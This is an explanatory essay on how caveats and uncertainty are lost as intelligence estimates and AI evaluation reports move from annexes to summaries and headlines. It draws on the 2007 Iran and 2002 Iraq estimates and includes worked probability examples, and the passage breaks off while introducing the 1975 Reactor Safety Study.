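# Layered summaries and technical annexes in intelligence and AI evaluation reports, and how uncertainty survives them

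## The layers of a report and the uncertainty they carry

A layered report presents the same findings at several levels of detail, from a headline down to an annex, for readers with different amounts of time. Intelligence agencies and AI developers both write reports this way. US intelligence agencies jointly produce National Intelligence Estimates, which assess questions such as whether another country is building nuclear weapons. Each estimate has a few pages of key judgments near the front. An AI developer publishes a system card, which describes the tests, risks and safeguards of a model it releases, and usually announces the model in a much shorter post.

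Nearly every finding in such reports comes with caveats about how likely it is, how good the evidence is, and where it does not apply. Almost none of these fit in the headline, so a reader who stops before the lower layers, which have room for all of them, can come away with a firmer finding than the writers intended.

### The parts of an intelligence estimate

The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program is a useful example because the government released its top layers and *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) reconstructs how the agencies produced it. Congress requested the estimate in a defense authorization act; senior officials and the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, can also request one. A national intelligence officer, the council's senior specialist on a subject, first writes terms of reference, which set the questions and divide up the drafting.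 An analyst, often on loan from the CIA, writes the text. Representatives of the agencies then review the draft together line by line and give each key judgment a confidence level. In 2007 this review took several rounds of several days each. The agencies that collected the intelligence submit formal assessments of their sources. Finally, the heads of the agencies, meeting as the National Intelligence Board under the director of national intelligence, approve the document.

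Readers see the estimate in a different order, starting with its title, *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*. Treverton points out that the title implied all of Iran's nuclear activity, civil and military, while the opening judgment concerned only weapons work. The public version then has a scope note giving the questions, a ten-year horizon and a cut-off date for the intelligence, followed by a page explaining terms such as "likely" and "high confidence". Officials copied that explanation from the body of the classified estimate.

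The key judgments filled three pages. The board chose to open with the judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003, because this was the largest change from earlier assessments. A footnote excluded Iran's declared civil uranium enrichment from the term "nuclear weapons program". The discussion after the judgments contained the full argument and its evidence. The whole estimate ran to 140 pages, with 1,500 source notes and an annex of alternative hypotheses about what newly acquired information might mean.

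Dissents, the recorded disagreements of bodies responsible for a joint report, have no fixed place in it. Any agency may dissent from any or all parts of an estimate, according to a document in the CIA reading room. In 2007 the drafters put the disagreements in brackets inside the key judgments. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, a 2009 memo for members of Congress, describes this as an improvement over leaving them to footnotes. An estimate may contain alternative views, but its conclusions are the official position of the director of national intelligence (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

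Briefers take the approved estimate to the president and senior policymakers, and Congress receives copies. Treverton remarks that members find estimates handy to request, "if not necessarily read". For a time in the 1990s the council called the key judgments the "president's summary", reasoning that assistant secretaries might feel they should read it even if the president didn't. The council's vice chairman and his own staff wrote that summary without the usual coordination, so the agencies that had argued over every line of the body did not have the same say in the pages most likely to be read.

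Officials described this procedure in 2007. Its present state is less clear, and if fewer agencies take part, fewer can record a disagreement. About 20 people have left the council or lost their posts there, including senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). Officials told Reuters, whose report appears in NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the council. A CIA spokesperson answered that the agency "participates fully". In Drudge Retort's version of the report, *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, the officials say the CIA stopped in 2025, and another US intelligence official says it has begun co-authoring some assessments again in recent months.

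### The parts of an AI evaluation report

An AI evaluation report has much the same layers as an intelligence report, but far less procedure behind them. The top layer is an announcement for customers and the press. A summary follows, then a body that describes the tests and their results, then appendices with methods and longer tables. Some material appears only in an unpublished version for the company or a government.

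The names and order of these documents vary. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, separates model cards, which cover a single model, from system cards, which cover a whole system as people use it, often with several models inside. Longer technical reports often accompany both. Google put the short model card for PaLM 2 in an annex to the longer technical paper.

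Outside a few legal duties to publish, the developer decides what goes into each layer. NTIA describes no counterpart to the National Intelligence Board or to an agency's right to dissent, but it does describe how uneven disclosure is as a result. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, but the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware and training method. NTIA complains that readers of such documents cannot tell whether a developer is withholding information or doesn't have it. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for caveats, because a missing caveat might mean that the developer had no doubts, never looked, or chose not to mention them.

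In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of this context developers and outside testers supply. They scored 20 reports on frontier AI systems, dating from 2023 to early 2025, on nine points from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.30 for limitations, 1.25 for the scope of the evaluation, 0.56 for assumptions, 0.35 for the testers' access and resources (such as time and computing power), and 0.15 for how the company chose and paid its testers. The scores measure only how thoroughly a report covers each point, so a report that openly explained why nobody had reviewed its methods would get full marks for review. They also don't show which layer held the information, so a limitation in an appendix counts as much as one in the first paragraph. The scores predate the system cards of 2026.

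### Six kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertainty" covers several things that a summary can lose separately. Here is an invented finding that contains six of them:

> Model M can probably break into a typical small company's network without human help, and would succeed in 30 to 55 percent of attempts. Two institutes have moderate confidence in this judgment, but a third considers such break-ins unlikely outside the laboratory. The finding does not cover networks that staff watch for intruders. Descriptions of some test networks were online before the model was trained, so its training data may have included them.

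The headline might read "Model M can break into company networks". Each omission misleads in its own way.

| Kind of uncertainty | In the invented finding | What a reader may believe without it |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "can probably" | The ability is certain |
| Analytic confidence | "moderate confidence" | The judgment rests on solid evidence |
| Numerical range | "30 to 55 percent" | Every attempt succeeds |
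| Dissent | The third institute's view | All the testers agree |
| Limit of scope | No networks under watch | Any company is exposed |
| Weakness in the source or test | Networks described online | The tests measured skill, with no help from memory |

Real estimates mix these kinds just as densely. Two sentences in the 2007 judgments contain a likelihood, a date range, a confidence level and a dissent. The agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iran probably would be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, judging this unlikely before 2013.

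The terms readers most easily confuse are likelihood and analytic confidence. Likelihood is how probable the writers think a statement is. Analytic confidence is how well founded they think their own judgment is. Suppose someone flips two bent coins. The first comes up heads 7 times in 10, the second 700 times in 1,000. The best simple estimate for the next flip is the same for both, a 70 percent chance of heads. If each coin then lands tails three times in a row, the estimate for the first drops to 7 in 13, or 54 percent, while the estimate for the second still rounds to 70 percent. The two estimates started out equal, but the second moved less because it was based on much more evidence.

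The page of definitions in the 2007 estimate draws roughly this distinction between likelihood and confidence. "Probably" and "likely" indicate a better than even chance, while "might" and "may" indicate that the analysts cannot assess the likelihood, usually because they lack information. High confidence generally means that the information is high-quality or that the nature of the issue permits a solid judgment, though by the same definition such a judgment can still be wrong. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that the analysts have serious concerns about the sources. A single sentence can call something likely and still express low confidence. The agencies assessed "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable fissile material, meaning that they thought it more likely than not but considered their grounds weak.

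However, the drafters did not keep to their own scheme. They gave a confidence level but no likelihood for the judgment, held with high confidence, that Iranian military entities had been working to develop nuclear weapons until 2003. A critic whose commentary appears in Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* argued that if the analysts knew this for certain, they had no need to write "we assess", and if they did not, they should have added something like "virtually certain". The blog Sources and Methods reworded a judgment about political reconciliation in Iraq to include both a confidence level ("low confidence") and a likelihood ("likely").

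Confidence levels and probability words often rise and fall together, since thin evidence seldom justifies "almost certainly". A writer on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) doubted that the two are independent at all. But the coins show that one can change without the other, and a reader deciding whether to act now or wait for better information needs to know both.

### Why reports have layers

The most obvious reason policymakers read only the summary is lack of time. Three pages of key judgments are quicker to read than the 140 pages they summarize. The Belfer Center advises policymakers to read important estimates in full, which suggests that they often don't.

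Secrecy also limits which layers of a report people can read. A hurried reader can still turn to the annex, but a reader without a security clearance cannot see a caveat that appears only in the classified body. *Intelligence Estimates*, a Congressional Research Service overview of how useful Congress finds these documents, reports an emerging consensus that public release has limits, partly because summaries lose some of the nuance. AI reports have the same divide between public and confidential information. NTIA gives information about large training runs as an example of what a developer might disclose to the government in confidence.

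Readers also differ in what they know. One commenter told NTIA that disclosures should let everyone from the general public to research experts understand a system "at their own level", which requires several degrees of detail. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, told NTIA that long model cards and system cards, though important, were not serving users or the people the systems affect.

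The key judgments of the Iran estimate reached readers they were not written for. The board had approved them for senior officials who knew the subject and had decided against releasing them. Days later the president declassified them, expecting a leak. Stephen Hadley, his national security adviser, said afterwards that the judgments would have read very differently if the drafters had meant them for the public from the start. Officials who knew the subject would know that civil enrichment was the main worry and that the opening judgment did not cover it, while newspaper readers had only the footnote to rely on.

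### When a caveat survives

To say that a caveat "survived" the trip from annex to headline can mean three things, and each needs its own test:

1. The caveat is present in the layer that the person reads.
2. The reader understands it.
3. It affects the decision.

The first test can be applied by comparing texts. The Iran footnote passes for readers who had the key judgments, but fails for those who saw only a headline about the halted program. Another point fails even for readers of the key judgments. Treverton observes that they never stated that the supply of fissile material, rather than the design of the weapon, would determine how quickly Iran could build a bomb, so even a careful reader could not have learned this from them.

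Understanding is harder to establish because it requires asking readers or testing them. Treverton writes that the footnote was "lost in the subsequent furor", but that could describe readers who never saw it, saw it but missed its importance, or understood it and had reasons to ignore it. Iran's president, who hailed the estimate as a great victory for his country, may have been in the last group, since he presumably knew what its enrichment plants were doing.

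The third test matters most for what this report calls a decision-critical caveat, one whose loss could change a reasonable reader's decision. In the invented finding, the limit of scope is critical for a hospital whose staff watch its network around the clock. For a regulator deciding whether Model M may go on sale, the third institute's dissent probably matters more. Other caveats can rightly leave a decision unchanged.

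Evidence for this test has to separate the caveat's effect from everything else that affects a decision. President Bush wrote that momentum for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese after the release. Those sanctions targeted the enrichment that the footnote had excluded, so a government that took the footnote seriously had little new reason to relax, though it may have wanted to for other reasons. An experiment can better isolate the caveat's effect by giving similar readers the same finding with or without the caveat and comparing their choices.

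A caveat can also pass the third test but fail the second. A minister who misreads "low confidence" as "unlikely" may well shelve a plan because of it. The caveat would then have changed the decision even though the minister misunderstood it.

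## The 2002 estimates of Iraq's weapons, followed through their layers

In September 2002, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Intelligence agencies usually take months to write an estimate, but they finished this one in a few weeks, days before Congress authorized the war on October 11. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the invasion, American inspectors found no revived nuclear program, no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones. *Case Study* (WMD Commission, 2005), the Iraq chapter of the commission's report to the president, called the main assessments "all wrong".

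The findings exist in several layers: a classified text of about 90 pages (including an annex), five pages of key judgments, a one-page summary for the president, and a white paper for the public. Most agencies believed that Iraq was buying aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, and the president's summary included the doubts about this. The agencies also reported that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, but the strongest doubt about that claim appeared only in the annex, on page 84.

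### The key judgments

Horrigan (2007), in *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reproduces the pages that the White House released in July 2003. The first paragraph of the key judgments asserts that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons" and, if left unchecked, "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade", then refers the reader to a dissent at the end by the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR). The second paragraph contains the sentence "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs" (weapons of mass destruction). A reader who stopped there would have learned that one agency disagreed and that the evidence had large gaps.

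However, the drafters blamed the gaps on Iraqi "denial and deception" and judged that they were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts. On that reading, thin evidence is a reason for more alarm. In July 2003, a White House official read the passage aloud to reporters and then called the regime's deception "a key part of the concern". The caveat had reached him intact, and he used it to support the case for war.

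A box at the end listed the agencies' confidence levels. They had moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. They had low confidence in their ability to assess when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons, whether he would attack the United States clandestinely, and whether he would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda.

### The aluminum tubes

Most agencies thought that Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. In the key judgments they called the purchases, together with attempts to buy magnets and machine tools, "compelling evidence" that enrichment was starting again. The Department of Energy's disagreement follows immediately in parentheses. The department agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program but thought the tubes probably had nothing to do with it.

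INR went further in its dissent. It found no "compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons effort, and thought it "far more likely" that the tubes were for something else, probably artillery rockets. It cited the very large quantities, the way Iraq tested the tubes, and Iraq's carelessness about keeping the purchases secret. The WMD Commission later stressed that the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The postwar inspectors also concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

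This dispute reached the top layer, a one-page summary of the estimate for President Bush. According to *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006), Tenet handed Bush the summary in early October 2002, and Bush read it in Tenet's presence. It attributed the enrichment theory to "most agencies" and added that INR and Energy "believe that the tubes more likely are intended for conventional weapons uses". Waas relied on records and unnamed officials, and the White House had refused to release the page, so outsiders could not check the account. Less than a week after reading the summary, Bush said in a speech in Cincinnati that Iraq had tried to buy "high-strength aluminum tubes and other equipment needed for gas centrifuges", but he did not mention the dispute.

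If Waas is right, this caveat was in the layer that the president read, and it was easy to understand. It still had no visible effect on what he told the public. In January 2003 a classified memo to Vice President Cheney, the national security adviser Condoleezza Rice and dozens of other officials described the disagreement again, adding that the International Atomic Energy Agency also thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. Only Secretary of State Colin Powell, whose department included INR, told the UN Security Council about the debate in February.

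The president's page may also have left out the reason to take the dissenting agencies seriously. The wording that Waas quotes from it names them but doesn't explain why their views mattered. In the key judgments, INR had at least explained that it was relying on the Energy Department's technical experts. "Most agencies" against two reads like the result of a vote, in which the majority deserves more trust. A senior CIA official told the commission that the FBI had "the same vote" as the Energy Department. The commission warned that such language can hide the fact that a dissenting agency knows more about the subject than the majority.

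### Uranium from Africa

On page 24 of the full text, the agencies wrote that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore and yellowcake", which is lightly processed uranium. A foreign intelligence service had reported that Niger planned to send Iraq several tons of uranium. The agencies said they did not know the status of this deal and could not confirm that Iraq had obtained any uranium. INR's opinion that the claims about Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" appeared 60 pages later, in the last sentence of a passage about aluminum tubes.

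The key judgments mentioned neither the claim nor the doubt, so a reader who stopped at the summary would have been less likely to be misled on this point than one who read as far as page 24. White House speechwriters drew on the body of the estimate for the January 2003 State of the Union address, in which Bush said that the British government "has learned" that Saddam had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. When critics attacked the sentence that July, Rice defended it by pointing out that the claim was in the estimate, according to the White House's *Press Gaggle with Ari Fleischer and Dr. Condoleeza Rice* (2003).

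A week later, at a background briefing for reporters, an unnamed senior official at the White House (2003) explained why the president and Rice had not known about INR's objection: "They did not read footnotes in a 90-page document." The official doubted that Bush had read every word of the estimate, but said he knew its contents from countless briefings. When asked, the official said Bush did not know that the State Department's analysts considered the claim highly dubious.

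One reporter found this hard to believe, since the first paragraph of the key judgments directs readers to INR's alternative view. The official replied that the alternative view was mostly about tubes and that the uranium remark was "literally the last sentence". But the estimate contained two INR statements. The first paragraph refers to the one at the end of the key judgments, which does not mention African uranium. The sentence about uranium was in the annex, so a reader who followed the reference would still have missed it.

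Doubts had also reached the White House by routes other than the lower layer, as Stephen Hadley, then Rice's deputy, disclosed four days later in the White House's *Press Briefing by Dan Bartlett and Steve Hadley* (2003). Tenet had telephoned him before the Cincinnati speech and asked him to remove a sentence about African uranium. In a memo of October 5 to Hadley and the chief speechwriter, the CIA described the reported amount as in dispute and questioned whether Iraq could get uranium from that source. In a second memo, sent to Hadley and Rice the next day, the CIA described weaknesses in the evidence and noted that it had told Congress it disagreed with the British on the subject.

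Hadley removed the sentence from the Cincinnati speech. When a similar sentence appeared in the State of the Union drafts more than three months later, he said, he did not remember the relevant paragraph of the first memo, though he was confident he had read it. The position of INR's dissent explains why someone might miss it in the estimate, but not how the claim got past an official whom the CIA had warned directly. He had read about the doubt in a short memo and acted on it once, but nobody attached the doubt to the claim for the next person who wanted to use it.

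*Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports from the Senate committee's inquiry that the intelligence agencies also dropped INR's dissent from some of their own later documents. One was a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 declaration to the United Nations.

### The classified wording and the public wording

The CIA published its white paper on October 4, 2002, a week before the vote. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares it with the declassified parts of the estimate and finds that "we judge" or "we assess" had disappeared from five findings. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports a similar comparison by the Senate committee.

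| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programs | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production", "probably including" the same four |
| Chemical stocks | "Little specific information"; probably at least 100 metric tons, possibly 500 | "Probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
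| Biological agents | "We judge" that Iraq has some and can deliver them | Iraq has some and can deliver them, "potentially against the U.S. homeland" |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence doubts that their main purpose is chemical or biological attack | No Air Force dissent |
| Confidence | A box rating selected judgments | No ratings |

The estimate gave a range for Iraq's chemical stocks whose lowest likely figure was a fifth of the highest, and warned that the agencies had little specific information behind either. The white paper dropped the range and the warning and kept only "probably". A member of the public reading it would know that the agencies were not certain, but would have no reason to suspect how uncertain they were.

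The removal of "we judge" is harder to assess. Intelligence officials told committee staff that they had removed such phrases "purely for stylistic reasons", because the white paper would represent the whole government and "we" no longer fitted. This is a plausible reason to drop the pronoun, but they could have written "US intelligence agencies judge" instead. Style also cannot explain why the confidence box and the names of dissenting agencies were missing. Where agencies disagreed, the white paper used phrases such as "most analysts believe", which could describe a few doubters scattered across the government, when whole agencies had rejected the finding.

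Carnegie lists several changes that made the public version less alarming, although the committee's vice chairman, Senator Jay Rockefeller, said that the changes "broke all in one direction", toward greater danger. The white paper left out a judgment that Iraq probably had genetically engineered biological agents, and a remark that Iraq had added much of its chemical stockpile in the last year. It also added "probably" to the sentence listing chemical agents. Carnegie stops quoting that sentence before the "probably" and calls the shortened version "unequivocal".

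The white paper was only partly a summary of the estimate. Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, published a draft of the paper from July 2002, two months before senators requested the estimate. The draft already had the same illustrations and much of the same argument. The National Security Council had asked for the paper in May, and officials later merged it with declassified parts of the estimate. So if a caveat is missing from the white paper, an editor may have deleted it, or it may never have been in the older draft. After a year of investigation, committee staff were still trying to find out how the differences had arisen, and nobody could tell them who had added the words about the US homeland.

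The most consequential sentence, "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", barely changed between the classified estimate and the white paper, and neither version included "probably". The Senate committee found that the analysts did not have enough information to write "has", so even a white paper that followed the estimate exactly would have repeated the mistake.

### The British dossier

The British government published its own paper on September 24, 2002. It came from the Joint Intelligence Committee, whose role resembles that of the National Intelligence Council in Washington. Prados compared it with a June draft and found that, as in the American paper, the changes added claims against Iraq or sharpened existing ones. He thinks the two governments were coordinating a public campaign. The similar timing fits that view, but it would also fit two allies responding separately to the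 same debate.

The American president then used the dossier as a source in his State of the Union address. Early drafts had a series of sentences beginning "we know". White House staff thought that listeners would find the claims more credible with sources attached, so the speechwriters added them. For African uranium they could cite the classified estimate or the British dossier, and they chose the dossier because it was public. The dossier did not include the doubts on pages 24 and 84 of the estimate, or the CIA's disagreement with the British, which Congress had already heard about. The British government continued to stand by the claim after the war, and the White House said that the British had additional information.

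The WMD Commission used the Butler Review, Britain's official inquiry into the quality of its intelligence. The commission noted that other major intelligence services had also believed that Iraq had forbidden weapons. The format of an American estimate cannot have caused a belief that other countries' analysts shared, though it could have affected how certain the belief sounded to American readers.

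### Who read past the summary

Senators could read the full estimate in two secure locations at the Capitol, starting ten days before the vote. It is uncertain how many did. Jackson's *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, published by FactCheck.org, quotes a 2004 Washington Post report that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary, according to congressional aides responsible for guarding the document. The American Spectator's *Intelligence Failure* also gives six, but takes the number from a New York Times Magazine article that cites a senator's 2005 television interview. Both reports may go back to the same count, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the number is right.

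In 2007 The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* gave the results of a survey of senators who had voted on the war. Twenty-two said they had read the full document beforehand, and the offices of 38 said they had not, which leaves 40 of the 100 senators unaccounted for. Jackson suspects that 22 is too high, since by then it was embarrassing to admit having voted on a war without reading the evidence. Several of the senators who had admitted it were running for president. But the aides may not have seen every senator who read the document. The true number could be anywhere from six to 22, which would still be a small minority of the Senate, or conceivably higher if some of the missing 40 had read it.

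Senator Bob Graham, the chairman of the Intelligence Committee, is the best-known reader of the estimate. He described it as "pocked with dissent, conditions, [and] minority opinions", urged colleagues to read all of it, and said that it had led him to vote against the war. Hillary Clinton, John Edwards, Chris Dodd, Sam Brownback and John McCain admitted to not having read it, and all five voted in favor. These six cases don't show that reading the full text changed votes, because people who choose to read 90 pages of classified analysis may differ from those who don't, and Graham, as the committee's chairman, certainly did. Comparing the votes of all the readers and non-readers would be more informative, but it would have the same weakness.

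Jackson doubts that wider reading would have changed many minds. John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy and later acting director, conceded that the key judgments needed more caveats, but said that anyone who read the document "from cover to cover" would find "ample material for serious debate". Both could be right, because readers might have had a better debate and still voted the same way.

### Long estimates and short headlines

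The WMD Commission blamed part of the problem on the format of the documents. At 90 pages, the Iraq estimate was almost twice as long as the average one. The commission argued that this length discouraged policymakers from reading past the key judgments, which had fewer caveats than the rest of the document. It also thought the estimate's bulk made the evidence for the judgments seem plentiful, in which case an annex can make readers more confident even if they never read it.

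The President's Daily Brief consisted of short articles that the president received each morning. The commission wrote that the articles' brevity left little room to express doubt and that their headlines left "no room at all". Some headlines were more alarming than the text beneath them. Articles on the same topic appeared day after day, which could look like growing confirmation even when every report came from one source. The answer to a policymaker's question often became another article, so one reader's interest could make a subject look more important to all the others. The commission suspected that officials who had followed the daily briefs through 2002 would then read the estimate's confidence ratings as higher than the agencies meant.

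The commission proposed replacing headlines with two- or three-word subject labels, such as "North Korea-Nuclear", which contain no claim to overstate. It also wanted the daily briefs to report sharp disagreements between agencies rather than leave them to long estimates. It was cautious about going further because only the president could say how he preferred to receive intelligence, and because it had seen only a limited sample of the briefs.

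A title that only named the subject would have helped with the estimate too. The commission observed that the actual title, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, revealed the conclusion. At the July 2003 briefing, a reporter asked whether the administration was backing away from its claims about weapons, and the official answered by reading out that title. With a title like "Iraq: weapons" he would have had to cite a finding. But readers who skip the text learn nothing from a neutral title, and those in a hurry will probably take their impression from the first sentence, which in this case was also too firm.

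### How much the layers explain

Arranging the layers better would probably have prevented some of these errors. If INR's opinion had been printed beside the claim on page 24, a speechwriter could hardly have copied the claim without seeing the opinion. A white paper that included the confidence ratings and named the dissenting agencies would have shown the public more accurately what the agencies believed.

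But every layer left out much of the uncertainty. Senator Pat Roberts, who chaired the Intelligence Committee in 2004, said that most of the key judgments were either overstated or unsupported by the raw intelligence, according to *Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence* (2004). The committee also found that the estimate did not adequately explain its uncertainties. The WMD Commission agreed that the agencies had failed to tell policymakers how thin their evidence was. In both accounts, the failure started with the analysts, before anyone wrote a summary.

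The annexes could have done little to warn readers about the claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories. The key judgments stated it without qualification, but virtually all the information came from one source, code-named Curveball, who was making it up. Serious doubts about him became known within the agencies only after they had published the estimate, so a senator who read every page in October could not have found them. Nobody passed these doubts on to Powell as he prepared his UN speech.

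The estimate misreported how analysts were divided over Iraq's drones. The Senate committee found that most analysts thought Iraq was developing them for conventional missions, but the estimate described a drone "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agent" and recorded the Air Force as the dissenter. Even a reader who weighed the dissent carefully would have mistaken the majority view for the minority one.

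INR and Energy challenged parts of the nuclear case, but the key judgments record no dissent from the statement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. If every caveat had reached every reader, the nuclear case would have looked weaker, but the agencies would still have seemed united on chemical and biological weapons. Even on the nuclear question, INR believed that Iraq was making "at least a limited effort" to acquire weapons-related capabilities, though it wrote that it lacked persuasive evidence of a coherent effort to revive the program. At the White House briefing, Dan Bartlett, the communications director, had this dissent in front of him but made it sound closer to agreement. He used the "limited effort" statement to argue that the dissenters also saw a revived program, "just not as robust" as the other agencies thought.

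The timing also makes an explanation based on layers harder to support. In August 2002, weeks before anyone requested the estimate, Cheney said publicly that there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. The administration had not asked for the estimate, and Kerr notes that it is unclear how far the document influenced the administration's judgments. Congress is a better place to look for an effect because its members asked for the estimate and then had to vote.

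Waas gives a second example of a finding that reached the president and changed little in his speeches. In January 2003 Bush received a one-page summary in which the agencies judged an unprovoked Iraqi attack on the United States unlikely, except in a war that threatened Saddam's survival or in revenge after one. INR thought an attack unlikely even in those cases. Bush and his officials continued to warn of Iraqi attacks. They may have understood the caveat but disbelieved the agencies, whose earlier work on Iraq they considered flawed, or decided that even a small risk was too much after September 11.

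Investigators disagree about whether political pressure affected the estimate itself. The WMD Commission found no evidence that it had, and reported that analysts universally denied it. Prados argues that pressure can work through self-censorship, which analysts would be reluctant to admit. He quotes Paul Pillar, a former national intelligence officer, who thought successful political influence is almost always subtle. The July draft of the white paper partly supports Prados. It shows that officials were preparing a public case before they had the analysis it supposedly summarized, but it cannot show what analysts would have written without that pressure. To the extent that Prados is right, moving INR's sentence to page 24 would have done little to change the white paper, because its sponsors wanted a case for war and had reason to leave the doubts out.

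## How summarizing removes qualifications

Even an editor who isn't trying to make a case for war will cut some qualifications, because a summary has to be shorter than its source and a sentence usually still makes sense without its "probably".

### From 150 words to nine

Here is an invented paragraph from an intelligence report, 150 words long:

> Ruritania is probably testing a new anti-ship missile. Satellite images show two launches since March, and one defector says the navy ordered them. Both missiles appear to have failed within a minute. We estimate the range at 150 to 400 kilometers, depending on the fuel load, which we cannot observe. If Ruritania keeps receiving guidance components from abroad, it could deploy the missile in two to five years. Without them, it probably could not do so this decade. Three of the five agencies that studied the images believe the navy wants the missile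 for attacking warships. Naval intelligence thinks it is more likely a practice target for air-defense crews, because the nose seems too small for a homing device. The fifth agency takes no position. We have seen no sign of work on a nuclear warhead, but we probably would not detect early work on one.

An editor who has to shorten this starts by selecting findings. Suppose she keeps the sentences about the missile's existence, range, deployment and purpose, along with naval intelligence's objection, and cuts the other five. The remaining 86 words are all the analysts' own, but readers no longer learn that both missiles seem to have failed.

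Next she replaces each range with one number. "150 to 400 kilometers" becomes "up to 400 kilometers", and "two to five years" becomes "as little as two years". Both phrases are accurate, but they give only the more alarming end of each range. Using the midpoint would also mislead, because "about 275 kilometers" would look like the analysts' best guess, although they never said the middle of the range was more likely than its ends.

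She then merges the agencies into "most agencies". Naval intelligence disappears, and so does its point about the missile's nose, which a reader could have asked someone to check. Finally she drops the condition about foreign components:

> Ruritania is probably testing a new anti-ship missile with a range of up to 400 kilometers. Most agencies believe the navy wants it for attacking warships and could deploy it in as little as two years.

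In the original, the three agencies' view concerned only the missile's purpose, but the merged version wrongly attributes the date to "most agencies" as well. The missing condition matters most to an official in charge of export controls, because the supply of foreign components was the only thing in the paragraph he could influence.

A headline writer working from these 37 words deletes the hedges:

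> Ruritania to deploy 400-kilometer anti-ship missile in two years

The headline omits "probably", "could", "up to" and "as little as". The editor had already cut the failed launches and the dissent, so the headline writer would have to go back to the full paragraph to restore them.

Selection can make a finding either more or less alarming. Another editor could have taken "Ruritanian missile tests fail" from the same paragraph. But deleting "probably" always makes a claim firmer.

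### Five likely judgments

Even a summary that keeps every "probably" can mislead when it puts several judgments side by side. Suppose it lists five: Ruritania is testing a missile, the navy wants it for attacking ships, engineers will fix the fault, foreign suppliers will keep delivering components, and the government will pay for production. Each is 80 percent likely. If the judgments are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the others, the probability that all five are true is

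0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

The list reads as one likely story, but there is a two in three chance that at least one judgment in it is wrong. The most likely outcome (41 percent) is that exactly four of the five judgments are true, and the reader cannot tell which one is false.

Judgments in real reports are seldom independent. All five might depend on one informant, who is 75 percent likely to be honest. If he is honest, each judgment is 95 percent likely to be true, and if he is lying, each is 35 percent likely. Overall, each judgment is still 80 percent likely to be true, but the chance that all five are true rises to 58 percent. That chance can't exceed 80 percent, which it reaches only if the judgments are always either all true or all false.

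Dependence between claims can also lower the probability that all of them are true. Suppose a spy agency knows that exactly one of its five couriers is a traitor but doesn't know which. Each courier is 80 percent likely to be loyal, but it is certainly false that all five are.

| How the five judgments are related | All five true | All five false |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | 0.03% |
| One informant behind all of them | 58% | 3% |
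| All stand or fall together | 80% | 20% |
| Exactly one is wrong | 0% | 0% |

A shared informant makes the whole story more likely to be right, but also about 90 times as likely to be completely wrong. The claim about Iraq's mobile laboratories, which came almost entirely from Curveball, was wrong in this way.

Sometimes a writer assumes the earlier judgments are correct when giving each percentage, as in "if the engineers fix the fault, the government will probably pay". Multiplying the percentages then gives the probability that all the judgments are correct, whether or not they are independent.

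Engineers use the same multiplication to estimate how safe a machine is. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) describes an accident that requires three failures, each with a probability of one in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the probability of the accident is one in a million. But a fire or an earthquake can cause several failures at once. If the three failures always happened together, the probability would be one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times higher.

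### The Reactor Safety Study

Lewis and his fellow reviewers were examining the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the three-year study, which cost about four million dollars. His team set out to estimate how likely serious accidents were at American nuclear power plants and how much harm they would do. No commercial reactor of the kind they studied had melted down, so they combined component failure rates with estimates of human error. They produced a main report of about 150 pages, eleven appendices and a separate executive summary, which together were nearly a foot thick.

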